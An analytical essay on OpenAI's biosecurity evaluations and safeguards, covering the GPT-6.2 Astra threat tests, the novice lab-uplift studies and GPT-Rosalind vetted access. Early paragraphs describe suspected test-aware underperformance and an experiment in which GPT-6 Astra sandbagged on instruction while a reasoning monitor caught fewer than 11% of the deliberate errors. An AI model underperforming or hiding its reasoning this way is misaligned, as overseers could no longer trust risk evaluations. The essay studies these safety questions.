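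OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether an unrestricted GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had told the experts to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge would. The Critical threshold concerns what an expert could do with the model, and an expert would ask better questions.

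thezvi doubted that GPT-6.2 deserved a Critical rating, though he was not confident that it didn't. He suspected that Astra had noticed the tests and underperformed on them, whether or not it did so deliberately. The new model did show more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also called it the best model in the world for scientists and claimed a record on a test that includes interpreting real biological data. Small gains on the dangerous parts of biology look a little odd beside that.

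In one experiment, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

The experiment showed that GPT-6 Astra could underperform when instructed to, but it didn't show that GPT-6.2 had done so unprompted. Refusal training can also lower test scores, and a model that is good at general science isn't necessarily good at inventing pathogens. thezvi admitted that his concern came more from a general worry about models deliberately underperforming than from these scores. Still, Ho and Berg had treated a poor score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, which holds only if the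 test measures the model's full ability.

In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold", the next level up. He took this to mean the threshold in biology. OpenAI is developing four representative scenarios to guide its analysis of threats and its choice of safeguards. It gives no date in the passage for when it expects a model to cross the threshold.

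### What happened at Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI gave the same kind of advance warning about cybersecurity in December 2025 and August 2026. In the August warning, it said that Astra might reach the Critical level. It then published an update on its preparations and the remaining risks before releasing the model, which it had by then judged to be Critical.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best available guide to what it might do if a model became Critical in biology. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra, monitored every use in which the model could operate tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It paused internal work that did not comply. It then released Astra to the public, so a Critical rating does not permanently rule out a release.

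With GPT-6.2, OpenAI made the default cybersecurity refusals stricter and acknowledged that this would also limit some legitimate research into software flaws. At launch, it planned to offer Astra with fewer refusals only to a small, separately approved group. Similar restrictions in biology would make vetted access even more important to researchers.

OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which could change these rules. But OpenAI still used the existing definition of High in biology in the September card, and it used the same High and Critical levels for GPT-6.2 in November.

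## What became of the summit, the laboratory studies and vetted access

OpenAI held its biodefense summit on schedule. According to Teran, government researchers and non-governmental organisations met in July 2025 to explore how OpenAI's models could help in biodefense, with some discussion of reducing dual-use risks. Teran does not name the participants or report any decisions, so it is unclear whether the meeting achieved anything.

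### The pilot at Los Alamos

OpenAI had also planned to study how well novices perform harmless laboratory tasks. Two studies published since then are close to what it planned, but other organisations ran them.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The participants had three days to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to take up a gene and produce a harmless protein.

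Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. A final chemical analysis found the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without it. With five people in each group, one person changes a group's result by 20 percentage points. Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the results consistent with uplift but did not claim to have demonstrated it.

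Their observations are more useful than the scores. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The final setup, which used o1, seemed to solve this, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested that a model could make misuse harder by refusing to explain how to operate particular laboratory equipment.

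They also thought such studies were too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. They recommended running one or more large studies to find out exactly where AI helps, then turning the findings into tests that developers could use on later models.

Los Alamos paid for the pilot. OpenAI provided the models, and two of its employees gave technical help.

### The randomized trial

In the second, much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without human guidance.

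The study mainly tested whether participants could grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these three core tasks stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
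| Grew cells successfully, those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no significant difference to the trial's main result, the number of people who completed the three tasks. But only nine people did, far fewer than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing.

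Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a further analysis that they had not planned. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, or from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, especially since the group with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers recorded.

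The trial therefore neither shows nor rules out meaningful uplift. Because OpenAI's definition of High sets no minimum gain, even a precise estimate of 1.4 would not determine the rating. The comparison still suits the threshold quite well, because the internet without language models is close to the tools of 2021.

The participants' experience helps explain why the models' high test scores did not lead to more success. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Novices may struggle to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, problems that don't arise when researchers give a model a written test.

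The study was also easier than a real attempt would be, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. Someone who completed all three tasks might still be unable to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

For the first six weeks of the trial, the OpenAI models that Hong and colleagues list included o3 and others that the company had not rated High. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. A small effect is therefore roughly what one would expect from OpenAI's ratings, and the trial is weak evidence about the company's 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

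The research organisation Active Site led the trial. The money came from Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded. Employees of OpenAI and several competitors helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, described the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed. It added that experts from neighbouring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, a benefit that a trial of novices cannot measure.

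### From GPT-Rosalind to GPT-Rosalind-6

OpenAI has done much more to develop vetted access. On 16 April 2026, it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug development. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that only qualified business customers in the United States could use it at first. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved users.

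In May, OpenAI added a programme for defensive work, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The company offered to sponsor access for developers building tools such as early-warning systems, and opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using AI to help design and evaluate medical countermeasures. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on its approach.

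The next version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, came out on 3 June. OpenAI gave it extra training in biology and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biological questions, though it was still supposed to refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) that the model's test results "met" the High threshold, but also that it was "treating" the launch as High. It placed the model below Critical.

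For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI also removed the monitors that block unsafe answers in real time, a safeguard it had described a year earlier. It relied mainly on vetting customers instead. Automated systems still look for signs of misuse, and OpenAI can investigate a customer or withdraw access, but it may catch someone only after the model has given a dangerous answer.

The Preparedness Framework allows this, but the quality of the vetting then matters much more. An honest organisation can have a dishonest employee, and an outsider might steal an employee's account. OpenAI requires customers to control access and guard against misuse by their own staff, so its safeguards depend partly on how well customers do this.

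GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on 30 October, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. It rated the new model High in biology and treated it as Critical in cybersecurity, as it had with Astra.

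On tasks contributed by working scientists, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 61.3%, up from 44.0% for version 5.5. Its score in medicinal chemistry rose from 28.9% to 49.6%. OpenAI produced these results itself, using the largest reasoning budget it tested.

On questions about risky biological know-how that is rarely published, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Because the two models have the same weights, Astra could probably have correctly answered many of the questions it refused. Counting refusals as correct raises the scores to 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 90.0% for Astra, which probably overstates Astra's ability somewhat.

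GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had refused 1.8% of the same questions. The newest model is therefore less restricted than Astra but more restricted than its predecessor, and it falls somewhat short of the "maximally helpful" models OpenAI described in June 2025.

The shared weights also limit how much protection vetting can add. Astra is publicly available, and anyone who gets past its refusals and filters can use the same underlying model that OpenAI gives to approved laboratories.

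### Who qualifies

By late 2026, OpenAI had several routes to vetted access, with different rules. Its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists most of them.

| Route | Who can apply | What they get | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tier | Organisations with an OpenAI business agreement | Versions of GPT-Rosalind for advanced biology, including GPT-Rosalind-6 for a limited number | Extra review; approved staff and internal work only |
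| Discovery tier | Organisations with an OpenAI business agreement | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for everyday research, such as analysing data and planning experiments | Additional safeguards and closer monitoring; no Research models |
| Academic plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind for approved members of the laboratory | No access through the programming interface (API) |
| Government access | Selected US government and allied partners | GPT-Rosalind for public health and biodefense | Approved uses only |
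| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified developers worldwide | Sponsored access and help with launching defensive tools | Projects must have a clear public benefit |

On 11 September, OpenAI ended the research preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). The launch of GPT-Rosalind-6 did not widen eligibility further.

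An applicant must show a legitimate mission, good oversight of its research, a credible use for the model and the ability to control who uses it. For applicants outside government, OpenAI also checks that the business is genuine. According to Infobae, customers using GPT-Rosalind-6 must have a qualified person review its output before they rely on it for experiments, publications or important decisions.

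These rules partly answer Teran's question about how OpenAI would vet researchers. But terms such as "credible" and "appropriate" leave OpenAI a lot of discretion, and the help page doesn't describe any way to appeal to someone outside the company.

### Should OpenAI choose the defenders?

OpenAI set out its case for giving defenders early access in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan dated 4 June 2026. The company expects other developers' models to gain similar biological abilities, so it wants trusted institutions to build defences before less responsible people can use those abilities for harm. The plan covers access for defenders, medical countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and response, and measurement of risks and benefits.

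Faster vaccine development would also help in natural outbreaks, so the argument does not depend on a bioterror attack ever happening. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is using GPT-Rosalind to try to develop vaccines faster. Buntz reported that this included work on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, caused by a strain with no licensed vaccine.

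An early start with a model is useful only if the rest of the work can keep up, and OpenAI acknowledged that progress in biology also depends on laboratories, manufacturing and health systems. It wrote that its work should be judged by results such as earlier warning and more effective countermeasures, but the plan has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets to judge them against.

Critics also objected to a private company deciding whom to trust. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian account of an article in TIME, reported their views after the April launch. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compared the situation to letting companies decide how much they may pollute drinking water. US congressman Mark DeSaulnier thought the federal government should have a role.

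The same article partly supports OpenAI's position. Peter Wildeford of the advocacy group AI Policy Network believed that the leading developers were restricting their models because they were genuinely worried. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, was frustrated when chatbots refused questions about viruses but thought they were right to refuse. OpenAI told TIME that vetted access let it provide more capable systems to verified users sooner while managing the risk.

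The critics have a good point about authority, because OpenAI sells access to GPT-Rosalind and so has a commercial reason to approve customers as well as a safety reason to reject them. Government oversight could provide an independent check on those decisions, though it would be less independent when the applicant was a government agency.

### Start-ups and DNA screening

OpenAI had also promised to help new biosecurity companies. One way it does this is through Rosalind Biodefense, which gives developers the model and practical help at OpenAI's expense. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* named Fourth Eon and SecureDNA as early partners working on DNA screening.

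Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. A simple system compares each order with a list of known threats, but it could miss a new design that works like a known threat and looks different. Fourth Eon is developing a system that screens sequences by what they would do. At the launch of Rosalind Biodefense, Fourth Eon's chief scientist said the company was looking forward to testing GPT-Rosalind in this work, so the partnership was at an early stage.

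Better screening could also stop someone who got dangerous advice from another developer's model, or used no model, but still had to order DNA. OpenAI recommended stronger screening in June 2025. In its action plan a year later, OpenAI mentioned synthesis screening only briefly, as part of the wider system of defences it wanted, and proposed no specific rules for it.
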